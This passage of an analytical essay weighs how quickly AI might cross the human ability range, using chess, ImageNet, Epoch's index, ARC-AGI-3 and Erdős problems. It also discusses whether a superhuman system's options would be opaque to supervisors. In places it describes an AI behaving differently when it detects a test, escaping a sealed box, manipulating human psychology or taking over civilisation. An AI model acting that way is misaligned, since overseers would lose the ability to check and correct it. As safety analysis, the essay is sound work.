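In *Making or breaking a thinking machine*, Grace (2015) had already argued against inferring fast AI progress from the similarity of human brains. Grace imagines a yard full of rocket cars that look almost the same, though some can do hundreds of miles an hour and others barely crawl. The slow ones have broken fuel tanks, which take only an afternoon to mend because nearly all of the design work has been done. An enthusiast building his own car might look at the yard and conclude that once his car reaches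 two miles an hour, a few tweaks will make it fast too, but he still has two centuries of design work left.

People may differ in the same way. Every generation picks up new harmful mutations, and natural selection removes them only gradually, so some people will always have brains that work less well than the shared design allows. This would be true whether the design was easy or hard to improve. Grace's most extreme example is a dead person, whose brain can closely resemble a living person's. AI became more capable than a dead person long ago, but nobody took that as a sign that it would soon surpass living people.

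I think Grace is right that similar brains don't imply a fast crossing of the human range, but her argument doesn't imply a slow one either. If harmful mutations explain why people differ in intelligence, we can learn very little from those differences about how hard intelligence is to engineer. The case for a slow crossing has to rest on the crossing times, which are separate evidence.

### Alexander's attempts to reconcile the two

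The blogger Scott Alexander initially found Yudkowsky's argument convincing. In his *Superintelligence FAQ*, he supported it with the example of Go, where programs went from never having beaten a professional in a fair game to beating the champion Lee Sedol within about six months. Grace's longer records changed his mind about the data but left him puzzled. In his 2017 Slate Star Codex post *Where The Falling Einstein Meets The Rising Mouse*, he tried several ways to reconcile Yudkowsky's argument with Grace's data.

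He first considered harmful mutations, which explain why people vary. But he thought they didn't address the main puzzle, because a mouse still seems much further from an average person than Einstein does.

Perhaps chess makes poor use of the brain. The brain does complicated calculations whenever someone catches a ball, yet most people can't multiply two-digit numbers in their heads. Alexander compares this to a child whose parents have locked her powerful computer so that it runs only Minecraft. She needs a calculator, so she builds one out of blocks in the game, and it does a few operations a second. Bad chess players may be working like this, while good ones may have found a way to use more of the brain's power. The wide range in chess would then be weak evidence about the range in tasks that brains evolved to do. Alexander's counterexample was driving, which relies on sight and movement,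 yet in 2017 self-driving cars seemed to have been stuck for some time between the worst human drivers and the best.

He also considered that machines might be far better than people at some parts of a task and far worse at others, so that their average falls in the human range. Self-driving cars, for example, have excellent reflexes but handle ice badly. But he found it suspicious that the average would fall there so often. A reader replied that people only hold contests between humans and machines where both sides have a chance, and not at tasks like filling in spreadsheets, where the computer would easily win.

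Alexander asked whether the human range might really be enormous. Suppose a mouse scores 10 on some universal scale, a chimpanzee 20, the village idiot 50, an average person 100 and Einstein 200. An AI that progressed steadily and took five years to get from zero to the chimpanzee's score would need another 45 to reach Einstein's, and it would spend more than 37 of those years between the village idiot and Einstein.

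Brain measurements don't settle which gap between species is wider, because the answer depends on the choice of scale. One measure that compares brain size with body size gives mice 0.5, chimpanzees 2.5 and humans 7.5. The gap from mouse to chimpanzee is larger as a ratio (five times against three), but the gap from chimpanzee to human is larger as a difference (five points against two).

Alexander stayed undecided, and he pointed out that a wide range would not be entirely good news. If evolution went so far beyond chimpanzees in so little time, intelligence may be easy to scale up once the basic design works. He compared it to the hydrogen bomb, which was very hard to invent but easy to make bigger by adding more hydrogen.

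### What Yudkowsky took back

In 2025 a Twitter user wrote that the biggest lesson of the last few years was that the village-idiot chart was completely wrong. Yudkowsky agreed that he had underestimated the distance, "at least partially out of youthful idealism", but added that his peers had clearly bet against him and that he had won. He put the distance at less than 7% of AI's 75-year history, or about five years. He also said that AI had arguably reached the village idiot's level only with GPT-4o or o1, two OpenAI models from 2024.

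Buck Shlegeris, an AI safety researcher, welcomed the admission. He had long seen the chart as the most obvious case in which Yudkowsky and his colleagues were badly wrong about how AI would go. Another researcher objected that the 2008 essay was about how much room there is above human intelligence, which recent AI hasn't tested. Shlegeris accepted this and said he had been sloppy, but Yudkowsky then said Shlegeris had understood the admission correctly. Yudkowsky explained that he had been wrong about how long AI would take to go from seeming like a village idiot to seeming like Einstein, but that he had not meant to take back anything about intelligence above Einstein's.

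Five years is short compared with the history of AI, but longer than Yudkowsky once expected. In his debate with Hanson, he described a fast local rise in capability as taking weeks or hours rather than years or decades.

His defenders replied that the slow crossing may be specific to LLMs. The internet has far more writing by ordinary people than by geniuses, so a model trained on it may quickly reach ordinary competence and improve only slowly after that. Or LLMs may reason poorly but make up for it with vast knowledge. Under either explanation, a different kind of AI, such as the brain-like system Byrnes expects, could still cross the human range quickly. Critics answered that the first explanation predicts a slowdown after the early gains from human text, and measured progress shows no sign of one. The admission is therefore good evidence about LLMs but weaker evidence about any different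 kind of AI that might replace them.

### Small differences near the top

Small differences in ability can also produce a wide range in performance. *Rapid capability gain around supergenius level seems probable*, an essay online by May 2024, argues that Einstein was only somewhat better than other leading physicists at seeing deep connections, yet achieved far more. In 1905, while working full-time at the Swiss patent office, he proposed that light comes in quanta, explained Brownian motion and introduced special relativity. His brain had not had three times as much training as an ordinary professor's. The essay concludes that, near Einstein's level, a small change in a system's design may greatly increase what it can do, even if it never improves itself.

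Readers objected that science rewards whoever makes a discovery first, so someone slightly ahead of everyone else can collect most of the great discoveries. We could then learn from Einstein's success that he was ahead of his rivals, but almost nothing about how ability grows in absolute terms. Another reader suggested that evolution never tuned human brains for abstract physics, so a lucky variation could help a lot. Developers already tune AI for abstract reasoning, which leaves fewer easy gains of this kind. Others doubted that raw intelligence set Einstein apart, and pointed to his creativity and willingness to pursue unfashionable ideas.

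The objection about being first seems the most damaging, but even if it is right, a new system could still be dangerous. An AI only slightly ahead of the best humans would also be first. If being first is what matters, that AI could have outsized effects, and developers who tracked only its test scores would see nothing unusual.

### When a system can skip the range

A simple model shows how big the steps between systems have to be to skip the human range. Suppose each new system is better than the last by the same amount, *J*, and the human range has width *W* on the same scale. Suppose also that the range is equally likely to fall anywhere relative to the steps.

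If *W* is at least as large as *J*, at least one system must land inside the range. If *W* is smaller, the range can fit in the gap between two systems. This happens when its lower end falls within the first *J* − *W* units of a gap that is *J* units long. So:

Chance that no system lands in the human range = max(0, 1 − *W*/*J*)

Suppose the human range is 5 units wide and each new system is 8 units above the last. A system skips the range only if the range's lower end falls in the first 3 units of that 8-unit step. If the lower end is equally likely to fall anywhere in the step, the chance is 3/8, or 0.375. With steps of 4 units, the chance is zero because each step is smaller than the range.

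Real steps are uneven, and a single large one can matter more than the average suggests. If nine steps are 1 unit long and one is 11, the average step is 2, so the formula gives a zero chance of skipping a range 5 units wide. But the range fits inside the 11-unit step for 6 of the 20 units where it could start, so the true chance is 0.3.

The assumption that the position is random may also be wrong. If AI lacked one last component, adding it would cause the biggest step at the point where a step can skip the most of the human range. But early commercial releases would make the steps near human level smaller.

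ImageNet allows a rough test of whether a new system could skip the human range, and the result depends heavily on who counts as an ordinary person. Before 2012, every team in the annual contest mislabelled at least 25% of the pictures. AI Impacts' *Effect of AlexNet on historic trends in image recognition* reports that a program called AlexNet then cut the error rate to 16.4% (AI Impacts' page on crossing times gives 15.3%), a step of about 9 percentage points. The median untrained person mislabelled 19% of the pictures and the trained person 5.1%, so the range was about 14 points wide and steps of 9 could not have skipped it. If the ordinary person is instead the best of the five untrained people, who mislabelled 11%, the range shrinks to about 6 points and the chance of skipping it rises to about a third.

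In chess, no new system came close to skipping the human range. The 2007 jump, equal to five years of progress at the usual rate, was roughly 230 rating points, while the human range is more than 2,000 points wide.

The Epoch Capabilities Index is the nearest thing to a common scale for AI in general. The research organisation Epoch AI produces it by combining results from many tests into one number. In Epoch's 2026 table of models, the largest step from one record-holder to the next is about 6 points, from OpenAI's o1-mini to o1. In *AI capabilities progress has sped up*, Epoch estimates recent growth at about 15 points a year, so that step equals about five months of progress. A step of that size could skip the human range only if the range were less than about 6 points wide.

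Nobody has calibrated the index on people, so its human range is unknown, but we can guess at it from Yudkowsky's remark. Epoch scores o1 at about 142 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, released in September 2026, at 167. If o1 was near the bottom of the human range and Astra has not yet passed the top, the range is at least 25 points wide, about four times the largest jump between successive record-holders in Epoch's table. A system would have to gain about 20 months of progress at once to skip it.

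### Fast crossings on single tests

AI scores on some recent tests have risen in much larger steps. FrontierMath Tier 4 is a set of mathematics problems so hard that an ordinary person would score zero. When Epoch launched it in July 2025, the best AI solved about 5% of the 50 problems. QbitAI's *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!* (2026) reports that GPT-6 Astra had scored 97.6% by September 2026. The model later solved the last problem no AI had solved, and Epoch declared the tier saturated.

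The two scores come from different sets of problems. In June 2026 Epoch published a corrected version with 43 problems in Tier 4, after finding errors in 42% of all FrontierMath problems. A model can't reliably get credit on a problem with a wrong answer key, so the corrections may explain some of the rise, but they can't explain most of a rise from about 5% to nearly 100%. That rise still took 14 months and several models.

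AI scores rose faster still on ARC-AGI-3, a test made of unfamiliar interactive puzzles. Humans can solve all of its environments. The best AI score at its release in March 2026 was 0.5%, by the ARC Prize Foundation's revised figures. Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 scored 30.16% in July, and GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% on 3 September. Astra also scored 99.9% that day with a different harness, the software that connects a model to the test. This harness used features OpenAI designed for managing what the model keeps in its context. The foundation treats 62.7% as the figure to compare with other models, so each of the last two gains was about 30 points. Using the 99.9% instead would make the gain over Opus 5 about 70 points, but much of that would come from the harness.

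These results don't show that AI is about to skip the human range in general. Developers concentrate on tests that AI still fails, so the tests people talk about most are likely to show the fastest gains. Percentage scores also show progress only between 0% and 100%, and two systems that both score 0%, or both score 100%, may differ enormously in ability. *Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence* argues that excellent performance on one type of task doesn't justify assuming broad ability beyond it, and that a system's odd errors don't by themselves rule out outstanding general intelligence.

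The same caution applies to cases where AI crossed the human range slowly. Early chess programs worked mainly by searching through possible moves, and the number of positions to check multiplies with every extra move ahead. As a reader of Alexander's essay pointed out, exponentially faster computers therefore produced only steady improvement. Chess programs took half a century to cross the human range partly because of this method, and a general system that learns in another way need not take as long.

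Fast gains on a single test matter most when the test measures the weakest necessary skill, the one holding AI back. An average such as Epoch's index can hide such a gain, because an AI might improve by 6 points on the index while its worst skill went from useless to excellent. To show that the gain had made a system generally capable, researchers would need to know which skills were holding the earlier system back, and a test like ARC-AGI-3 measures only one skill that might be doing so.

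## What it means for an option to be beyond human reach

If a new system did skip the human range, it would be dangerous mainly because of what it could think of doing. People can miss an option they are physically able to take, either because they never think of it or because they hear of it and wrongly dismiss it. Someone who has forgotten the combination of a safe can't come up with it, though they would know at once if a number worked. In the 1840s, many doctors heard Ignaz Semmelweis's advice to disinfect their hands before delivering babies and rejected it, although it saved lives.

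Finding an option takes both abilities: generating it and recognising that it would work. Together they give three grades of option:

- *Findable options*: people would find them with more time.
- *Checkable options*: people would not find them, but could confirm that they work if somebody showed them.
- *Opaque options*: people would not recognise them as effective even if somebody showed them in advance.

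Factoring a number is a simple example of a problem whose answer is easier to check than to find. It takes a while to find two whole numbers above 1 whose product is 8,051, but anyone can confirm that 83 times 97 is right. For some numbers with many hundreds of digits, nobody knows how to find the factors in a reasonable time, yet a computer can check a proposed answer almost instantly.

The grades matter to anyone who supervises an AI. A supervisor with enough time and staff could have thought of a findable option before the AI did. The supervisor won't foresee a checkable option, but can still judge the plan before the AI carries it out. An opaque option can get past even a careful reviewer, who may read the whole plan and conclude that it would have no effect.

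"With more time" needs a limit, because people with unlimited time and a reliable test could find anything by trying every possibility.

### A counting example

Suppose a plan has ten steps, each step offers 20 choices, and only one plan works. The number of possible plans is:

Choices per step ^ number of steps = 20^10, or about 10^13

A person who checked one plan a second for a year, without sleeping, would get through about three in every million of the possible plans. A machine that checked a million plans a second would cover them all in about four months. So would a million people working at the same pace as that one person, if they divided the list without overlap. Either more speed or more people would therefore be enough to check every plan of this length.

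With 15 steps there are about 3 × 10^19 plans, and the same machine would need about a million years to check them all. The five extra steps cancel its whole advantage. To find the plan in time, an agent has to rule out most choices without checking them. Programmers call this pruning.

| Choices left at each of 15 steps | Plans to check | At one a second | At a million a second |
|---|---|---|---|
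| 20 | 3 × 10^19 | a trillion years | a million years |
| 10 | 10^15 | 32 million years | 32 years |
| 5 | 3 × 10^10 | about 970 years | 8.5 hours |
| 3 | 1.4 × 10^7 | 166 days | 14 seconds |

A slow thinker who can narrow every step to three choices finishes within six months, while a thinker who is a million times faster but can't narrow the choices needs a million years. With 20 choices at each step, a millionfold gain in speed lets an agent search plans that are fewer than five steps longer. Narrowing those 20 choices to three makes the longest plan it can search nearly three times as long, whatever its speed. Bostrom draws this distinction between superintelligence through speed or numbers and superintelligence through better thinking.

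Chess players prune in this way. An average position in the middle of a game allows about 40 moves, so looking two moves ahead for each side involves about 2.5 million positions. No human can examine that many, so grandmasters recognise patterns and consider only a few promising moves.

Pruning helps only if the agent keeps the right choice. If the agent has a 90% chance of doing so at each step, the working plan survives all 15 steps only about 21% of the time. Better thinking therefore means discarding many choices but rarely the right one.

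The problem also has to contain clues for better thinking to help. If a lock clicked whenever one of its 15 dials was right, even a dull thief could open it in at most 300 tries. If the lock gave no clues, a genius would have no basis for ruling out any combination and would do no better than a dull thief who worked equally fast. Better thinking helps most between these extremes, when clues exist but are hard to read.

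The example also assumes that a check is quick and always right. If a check requires an experiment that takes months, thinking faster saves much less time. If people can't tell a working plan from a useless one, as with opaque options, they could read the whole list and still not find the plan that works.

### Rich domains and uncontainable agents

Yudkowsky defined terms for such cases on Arbital, an online encyclopaedia that covered AI alignment. He calls a domain *rich* relative to human intelligence if people can't search it for all the best strategies because it is too large and irregular, and can't easily use its known rules to prove that an outcome is impossible. Arbital's *Advanced agent properties* gives the related test that in a rich domain, more computing power keeps producing better solutions. A combination lock that gives no clues fails this test, however many combinations it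 has.

Noughts and crosses is not rich, because people can learn to play it perfectly. On the board, even a superintelligence could only draw against someone who knew the basic strategies. Off the board, it would have more options. Yudkowsky (2015) points out in *Cognitive uncontainability* that a machine able to turn its own circuits into a radio might get onto the internet and offer a bystander $20,000 to punch its opponent in the face. In a real game of chess, a player could also bribe the referee, drug the opponent or move a piece while nobody is looking.

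An agent is *cognitively uncontainable* in a domain if people can't think of all its possible strategies and can't say precisely what it can and can't do. An agent may be uncontainable in only some domains. For example, a novice can't imagine everything a strong chess program might do on the board, but knows that it won't knock the board over.

An agent is *strongly* uncontainable if it also knows facts that people don't, and can use them to form strategies that people wouldn't recognise as successful in advance. If you asked somebody in the tenth century how people a thousand years later would cool their houses, they might suggest building somewhere colder or running a stream through the living room. If you showed them the blueprint of an air conditioner, they would have no reason to expect it to cool anything, because they wouldn't know how pressure affects temperature or that electricity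 can drive a compressor. The air conditioner is an opaque option for them. An agent can be uncontainable in the ordinary sense even if all its options are checkable.

A person who can't understand a plan just by looking at it may understand it once it is explained. A tenth-century scholar could have learned the physics behind an air conditioner, or stood in front of a working one and felt the cold air. Arbital leaves open whether people would fail to understand some useful ideas even after an explanation, as a chimpanzee would with an air conditioner. An explanation also helps a supervisor less if the AI is the only source for the facts in it.

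Yudkowsky thinks almost all real-world problems are rich, or may be for all anyone knows, because most things in the world affect many other things. He says people should assign at least a one-in-three chance that a superintelligence is uncontainable, unless its options are about as limited as reporting whether a mathematical statement has a proof. That is a good reason to be careful, but it is much weaker than claiming that every superintelligence would have strategies nobody could imagine.

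### Predicting the winner without the moves

People can know a lot about an agent they can't contain. Arbital's *Vinge's Principle* states that where perfect play isn't possible, less intelligent agents can't predict the exact moves of more intelligent ones. The principle is named after Vernor Vinge, who tried to write a story about the first human with amplified intelligence. Arbital's *Vingean uncertainty* quotes the reply he got from the editor John Campbell: "Sorry—you can’t write this story. Neither can anyone else."

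If you knew every move the chess computer Deep Blue would make, you could play as well as it did by making those moves yourself. So to build a program that played better than they did, its programmers had to give up the ability to foresee its moves. They could still predict that it would try to win and would usually beat them.

Yudkowsky gives a more ordinary example in *Belief in Intelligence*. A friend drives you to the airport through a city you don't know. You can confidently predict that you will arrive, even though you can't predict any of the turns. You only need to know that your friend wants you to catch the flight, plans well enough and knows the roads.

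Arbital uses an imaginary chess player called RandomBlue to explain how you can predict who will win a game without predicting the moves, even though the moves determine the winner. Before each of Deep Blue's moves, you write down how likely you think each legal move is. RandomBlue then picks its move at random with those probabilities. Your forecast for the next move is the same for both players, but you expect Deep Blue to beat you and RandomBlue to lose. If Deep Blue makes a move you thought unlikely, you assume you missed something and lower your estimate of your chances, whereas you would assume the same move from RandomBlue was a blunder. You can hold these different expectations because you can't work out where every possible sequence of moves would lead. Knowing that Deep Blue chooses moves *because* they lead to a win partly makes up for this.

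A reader of Yudkowsky's essay objected that a predictable result with unpredictable steps is nothing remarkable. A thermostat set to 20°C keeps a room at 20°C, and its owner can predict that without knowing when the heating will switch on. The reader is right that this kind of predictability is no sign of great intelligence, but the owner has to know the setting to make the prediction. *Isn’t it impossible to predict the behavior of a superintelligence?*, on the website If Anyone Builds It, says that smarter AIs make it easier to predict that they will reach whatever destination they are steering toward, but someone who doesn't know the destination still can't predict the outcome.

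Luck also limits the prediction. In poker, according to *Playing in the dark*, a strong professional's edge over a competent player is only about 5% of the money wagered, and luck outweighs skill over fewer than roughly a hundred thousand hands. Chess has no dice or hidden cards, so the better player wins much more reliably. A real-world contest could resemble either game, and if it is more like poker and only one round matters, the better planner could easily lose.

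### Yampolskiy's proof

Yampolskiy (2019), in *Unpredictability of AI*, turns the chess argument into what he calls an impossibility result. He defines unpredictability as people's inability to "precisely and consistently predict" the specific actions an intelligent system will take, even if they know its final goals. His proof has four steps:

1. Suppose that a person can accurately predict a superintelligence's decisions.
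2. That person can then make the same decisions.
3. The person is therefore as smart as the superintelligence.
4. But a superintelligence is by definition smarter than any person, so the supposition is false.

*On Controllability of AI* (2020) repeats the proof unchanged. It is valid only with some assumptions that the four steps leave out.

The claim that Deep Blue's programmers couldn't predict its moves assumes that they had no help from a computer. A reader on Arbital asked why somebody couldn't run the program by hand to find its exact next move. In principle they could, but it would take far too long. A second computer running the same program could do it quickly if it had the same inputs and random numbers. Arbital therefore says that the programmers lose the ability to predict the moves without the aid of a machine. This matters for safety because developers can often test a copy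 of an AI before they let the AI act. The copy may behave differently if it can tell that it is in a test, because its inputs are then different.

The proof also assumes that being smart consists of making certain decisions, so anyone who makes the same decisions is equally smart. This is reasonable for chess, where the moves decide the result, but less reasonable if being smart includes being fast. Someone who takes a century to work out what the system would decide in an hour reaches the same decisions but is far less capable.

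Even with both assumptions, the conclusion is weak. The proof rules out predicting every one of a system's decisions, but there may be only a few that people can't predict. Perfect prediction would hardly ever happen anyway. If a person had a 90% chance of predicting each move in a game, and each guess were independent, they would have about a 1.5% chance of predicting all 40 moves. However, the four moves they would typically get wrong might be the ones that win the game.

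Yampolskiy accepts that people can do better than random guessing, and he quotes writers who expect to predict quite a lot. Bostrom suggested that competing superintelligences would follow some familiar rules of economics, and Michael Nielsen suggested that the laws of physics would exclude some futures. Yampolskiy still concludes that unpredictability means AI can never be completely safe, but that doesn't follow from the proof. Someone who can't predict a machine's next move at noughts and crosses can still know that it won't win. A safety guarantee could in principle work the same way, by limiting results without requiring anyone to predict the steps. Whether anyone can find such a guarantee for a rich domain is a much harder question.

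An agent can be unpredictable without having better options. A coin flip is unpredictable, and so is a driver's choice between two equally good roads. The proof also doesn't show whether people would understand the system's actions once they saw them. A system could be unpredictable in Yampolskiy's sense even if people could find or check all of its options.

### Knowledge or intelligence?

The air conditioner, the best-known example of an opaque option, is a poor example of superior intelligence. People in the twentieth century had much the same brains as people in the tenth. They could build air conditioners because many generations had written down their discoveries and passed them on. AI Impacts' *Counterarguments to the basic AI x-risk case* makes the same point with Alice, a Stone Age genius who may struggle all day to get a pot of water, and Bob, an average person today who can order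 drinks from across the ocean. Most of Bob's advantage comes from what other people passed on to him.

The example therefore supports the claim that someone with a thousand years' more science would have options we couldn't understand, but not that a more intelligent system would have them on its first day. Such a system would get most of its facts about the world from human records, so people already know or once knew most of them.

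Yudkowsky can reply that his definition requires only that the agent know facts people don't, wherever it got them. That defends the definition, but anyone arguing that an AI could start above human intelligence still has to explain how the new system gets such facts.

An AI might combine facts that no one person knows all of. If science has a thousand specialities, there are nearly half a million pairs of them, and many pairs probably have no expert in both. A system that had read everything could find plans that need two or more specialities. But people could check most of these plans by having a specialist from each field check the part they understood.

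It might also learn more from the same evidence. *Interpreting Yudkowsky on Deep vs Shallow Knowledge* includes the argument that Einstein must have ruled out most of millions of possible formulations before he checked a few numbers, because so few checks could not otherwise have led him to the right one. A system that was much better at pruning theories in this way could discover new laws from data that people already have, and plans based on those laws could be opaque. However, Einstein's colleagues could follow his arguments once he published them, so his example is better evidence for checkable options than for opaque ones.

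A plan can also be opaque because the argument for it is too long for a person to check. If the argument had a billion simple steps, a person checking one per second would need about 32 years to get through it, even if every step used familiar facts. Software could check a mathematical argument of that length, but not most arguments about how people or governments will react.

The objection about knowledge is also less reassuring than it first seems. A comment on *The Futility of Intelligence* observes that a modern person trying to take over ancient Rome would rely on technology and foreknowledge, whereas an AI trying to take over modern civilisation might have those advantages and be more intelligent as well. That is possible, but the AI would still have to get the technology from somewhere. An AI that started above human intelligence would be likely to find checkable options almost at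 once. It would probably not find most opaque ones until it had learned something new about the world, and how long that takes depends partly on experiments.

Human psychology may be an exception. It is complicated and poorly understood, and people have often been slow to notice the tricks that work on them. Without running any experiments of its own, a system trained on a huge amount of human writing might pick up patterns in how people respond that no psychologist has described.

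### Surprises from less able systems

An AI can have options that people didn't foresee without being above human level. Yudkowsky says that a system less competent than people overall could still surprise them by searching a part of a rich domain that they handle badly. He thinks most anecdotes about algorithms doing surprising things fit this description. In one well-known case, a program that evolved circuits by trial and error, with no understanding of electronics, used transistors to form a radio.

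In the ten-step example, a person who checks one plan a second for a year examines about 32 million of the 10^13 possible plans. Suppose a machine works at a tenth of that speed for the same time, and both choose plans at random. The machine examines about 3 million plans, and the person has seen only about ten of them. If the machine finds a plan that works, it will almost certainly be new to the person, even though the machine searched more slowly.

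A stupid searcher that thinks in an alien way can be more surprising than a clever one that thinks as people do. This is a problem for Yampolskiy's rule of thumb that the amount of surprise is roughly proportional to the gap in intelligence between the agent and the observer.

An AI also doesn't need to start above human intelligence to find options people didn't foresee. Someone who expects years of human-level AI should still expect some of those systems to do things nobody thought of. Someone who thinks a high start is especially dangerous can answer that isolated surprises are much less dangerous than a long plan with many unfamiliar steps. This seems right for systems that search blindly, because they find a good trick only now and then, while a system with good judgement could find one at every step and fit them together. But a human-level system with ordinary judgement and an unusual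 way of searching would fall somewhere in between, and people could find it hard to supervise even if it isn't smarter than they are.

### Where known rules limit surprises

The best reason to doubt that a superintelligence would have endless unforeseen options is that people understand some domains very well. Chemists know the precise rules of chemical reactions and how they follow from the behaviour of molecules, so they can be confident that no agent, however smart, will turn lead into gold with ordinary chemical reagents.

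Such a limit applies to a method, though, and an agent usually cares about a goal. Nuclear reactions can turn other elements into gold, and an agent that wants gold can also buy it. To show that a goal is out of reach, people have to rule out every way of achieving it, including those that involve other people. This is why Yudkowsky warns against treating a domain as narrow just because its official rules are simple.

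Some limits hold on every route. AI Impacts' *You Can't Predict a Game of Pinball* finds that when a ball bounces off round obstacles, any small error in aiming grows at each collision. If each bounce made the error ten times larger, for example, aiming a million times more precisely would let a player predict only six more bounces. As in the counting example, a huge improvement adds only a small, fixed number of steps. AI Impacts suggests that weather forecasts have a similar limit, so AI probably couldn't predict the weather much further ahead than people can.

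AI Impacts uses the word *headroom* for the room to improve on human performance. Headroom is small where people are already close to the best possible result, as with solving a Rubik's cube reliably or designing a fork. In such domains, a smarter system would find new options, but they would hardly be better than the old ones. AI Impacts guesses that the domains that matter have a lot of headroom, but considers the question open.

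*Taxonomy of AI-risk counterarguments* lists a more sweeping sceptical view, that human intelligence already covers most of what intelligence can do and no "secret paths" remain. The air conditioner example is a good reply to this view, but a poor argument for a high start. People in the tenth century could have said the same, and they would have been wrong about almost everything that physics and chemistry later made possible. The sceptic needs a reason to think that ours is the first generation to have found nearly all the useful facts. We have such a reason for parts of physics and chemistry, where predictions are extremely accurate, but hardly any for biology or human psychology.

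Developers might try to keep an AI within well-understood domains by running it on a sealed computer and restricting what it can tell people. Its options would then be few and simple, as in noughts and crosses. In his notes on strong uncontainability, Yudkowsky asks how confident anyone could reasonably be, under the best conditions, that such a seal had worked. He asks whether the answer is more like 20% or 80%, but doesn't settle on a figure. Restricting what the AI can say also makes it less useful, since developers build such systems to get useful answers, and an answer that changes what people do gives the AI some influence over the outside world.

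## What systems that outperform humans have found

Several AI systems have already beaten the best humans at a task or solved a problem that the best humans had failed to solve. Each result gives some evidence about whether a more capable system's options would be findable, checkable or opaque. Most results so far are findable or checkable, partly because developers mostly use AI on problems where a computer can check whether an answer is right.

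### Moves that people learned from

The best-known surprise is move 37 by DeepMind's Go program AlphaGo in its second game against Lee Sedol, in March 2016. AlphaGo put a stone where professionals almost never played at that stage, and commentators at first suspected a mistake. The program estimated that a human would choose the move about once in 10,000 times. AlphaGo won the game, and professionals came to admire the move.

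AlphaGo's Move 37 was probably a checkable option that experts needed time to verify, rather than an opaque one. Experts still doubted the move after seeing it on the board, but they had only minutes to think, and they did not firmly judge it to be bad. AlphaGo also played many other good moves in that game, so its win doesn't show how much this one helped.

In *Superhuman artificial intelligence can improve human decision-making by increasing novelty*, Shin, Kim and colleagues (2023) studied how professional Go changed after superhuman programs appeared. They used a superhuman program to judge more than 5.8 million moves that professionals played between 1950 and 2021, comparing the estimated chance of winning after each move with the chance after the program's own choice. They found that professionals made significantly better decisions after superhuman programs arrived. Professionals also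 played more moves that nobody had played before, and these novel moves became associated with better decisions.

People could use much of what the Go programs had found. That suggests many of the discoveries were checkable but doesn't prove it, because players can copy a move without understanding it. A professional who plays a strange opening because a program recommends it is relying on the program's record. The study rates moves higher when they agree with a strong program, whatever the player's reason for choosing them. Other aspects of professional Go may also have changed in those years, and Shin and colleagues claim only that the programs may have prompted players to break away from traditional strategies.

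In *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap*, Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2023) extracted new chess concepts from AlphaZero, which had learned the game without human examples, and tried to teach them to four top grandmasters. The players solved positions that illustrated a concept, studied AlphaZero's choices, and then tried new positions. All four did better on the new positions than on the first set. Schut and colleagues conclude that AlphaZero may have knowledge that humans lack but can understand.

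The sample was only four players, and practice at that kind of puzzle could explain some of their improvement. The method also kept a concept only if a weaker version of AlphaZero could learn it from examples, so any concept too strange to teach would probably have been dropped before a grandmaster saw it. The experiment is therefore good evidence that people can learn some superhuman chess knowledge, but it couldn't have produced much evidence of knowledge they can't learn.

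People can't recognise some of the best moves in chess. For every position with seven pieces or fewer, computers have worked backwards from checkmate to find the best move. In one such position, the stronger side can force checkmate but needs more than 500 moves to do it. A grandmaster shown one of the early moves couldn't tell that it brought checkmate any closer. The computer found these moves by going through every position, so a machine doesn't need to be intelligent to produce options that people can't recognise. However, this kind of search works only when the whole domain fits in a computer's memory.

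### Open problems in mathematics

Many mathematical problems have answers that are hard to find but easy to check. In 2025 Google DeepMind's AlphaEvolve, which uses language models to propose changes to programs and keeps the ones that score best, improved on a 1969 method for multiplying matrices (grids of numbers). Volker Strassen had shown how to multiply two 2-by-2 matrices with 7 multiplications instead of the usual 8. His method can be applied at two levels to multiply two 4-by-4 matrices with 7 × 7 = 49 multiplications. AlphaEvolve found a way to do it with 48 when the entries are complex numbers, and mathematicians soon produced a 48-multiplication version that doesn't need complex numbers. Anyone can check the formulas by multiplying them out. The mathematicians' quick follow-up suggests that AlphaEvolve's method may not have been far beyond human reach.

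The Jacobian conjecture is a more striking example. It concerns polynomial formulas that move the points of a space. Roughly, it states that if the formulas meet a certain condition on how they stretch the space, other polynomial formulas can undo them. A set of formulas that met the condition but sent two points to the same place would refute it. In July 2026 the mathematician Levent Alpöge presented one in three dimensions and said he had found it using Anthropic's Claude Fable 5. Mathematicians had worked on the conjecture for decades, but a computer can check a counterexample like this very quickly.

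These successes don't show how often AI fails. *FrontierMath Erdős* (Adamczewski and Bloom, 2026) tried to measure this. Thomas Bloom runs a website that collects the many hundreds of problems posed by the twentieth-century mathematician Paul Erdős. From the 652 still open in August 2026, he picked 68 conjectures whose solution would merit a paper in a high-level journal if a human produced it. Each AI had one attempt at each conjecture, with $300 of computing and 72 hours. It had no internet access, but it had an offline library of 476,000 mathematics papers.

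The AI could prove a conjecture true or false, but it had to write the proof in Lean, a programming language in which a computer can check every logical step. GPT-6 Astra resolved two of the 68 conjectures, and the other four models resolved none. Adamczewski and Bloom then gave Astra further attempts, often with a larger budget, and it resolved three more.

| Problem | Question | Result | Successful attempts | Cost of each success |
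|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | How small can the largest of *n* numbers be if all their subsets have different sums? | Disproved | 2 of 4 | $405 and $1,384 |
| 74 | Can a network need infinitely many colours if every finite part is almost two-colourable? | Disproved | 6 of 6 | $47 to $271 |
| 126 | How many different primes must divide the sums of pairs from *n* numbers? | Proved | 4 of 4 | $154 to $249 |
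| 548 | Must a network with enough links contain every tree of a given size? | Proved | 1 of 3 | $363 |
| 571 | How fast can a network's links grow in number if it avoids a given pattern? | Proved | 1 of 3 | $617 |

Problem 1, which dates from 1931, concerns sets of positive whole numbers in which every subset has a different sum, such as {1, 2, 4, 8} and {3, 5, 6, 7}. A set of *n* numbers has 2^*n* subsets, and Erdős conjectured that the largest number in such a set must always be at least some fixed fraction of 2^*n*. The ratio of the largest number to 2^*n* is 8/16, or 0.5, in the first example and 7/16, or about 0.44, in the second. Mathematicians had got the ratio down to about 0.22 with bigger sets. Astra disproved the conjecture by showing that the ratio can be as close to zero as anyone likes.

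Astra's proof doesn't specify how big the set has to be, so there is no list of numbers to inspect. Verifying the result means checking the argument itself, which Lean has done. While trying to understand the proof, Bloom rewrote it in terms of lattices (regular grids of points), which he found more natural.

A machine has confirmed every step of all five solutions, but it is harder to tell whether people would have found them with more time. Problem 548, the Erdős–Sós conjecture, had been open since 1962, yet Astra's proof is short and works by counting the same collection of things in two ways. Astra also found three different proofs for problem 126, all elementary. Adamczewski and Bloom point out that a small change to existing methods that everyone had missed may solve even a famously hard problem. At first sight, these proofs seem to be examples of this. Bloom thinks the proof for problem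 571 is the most difficult of the five and expects it will take some time to understand properly.

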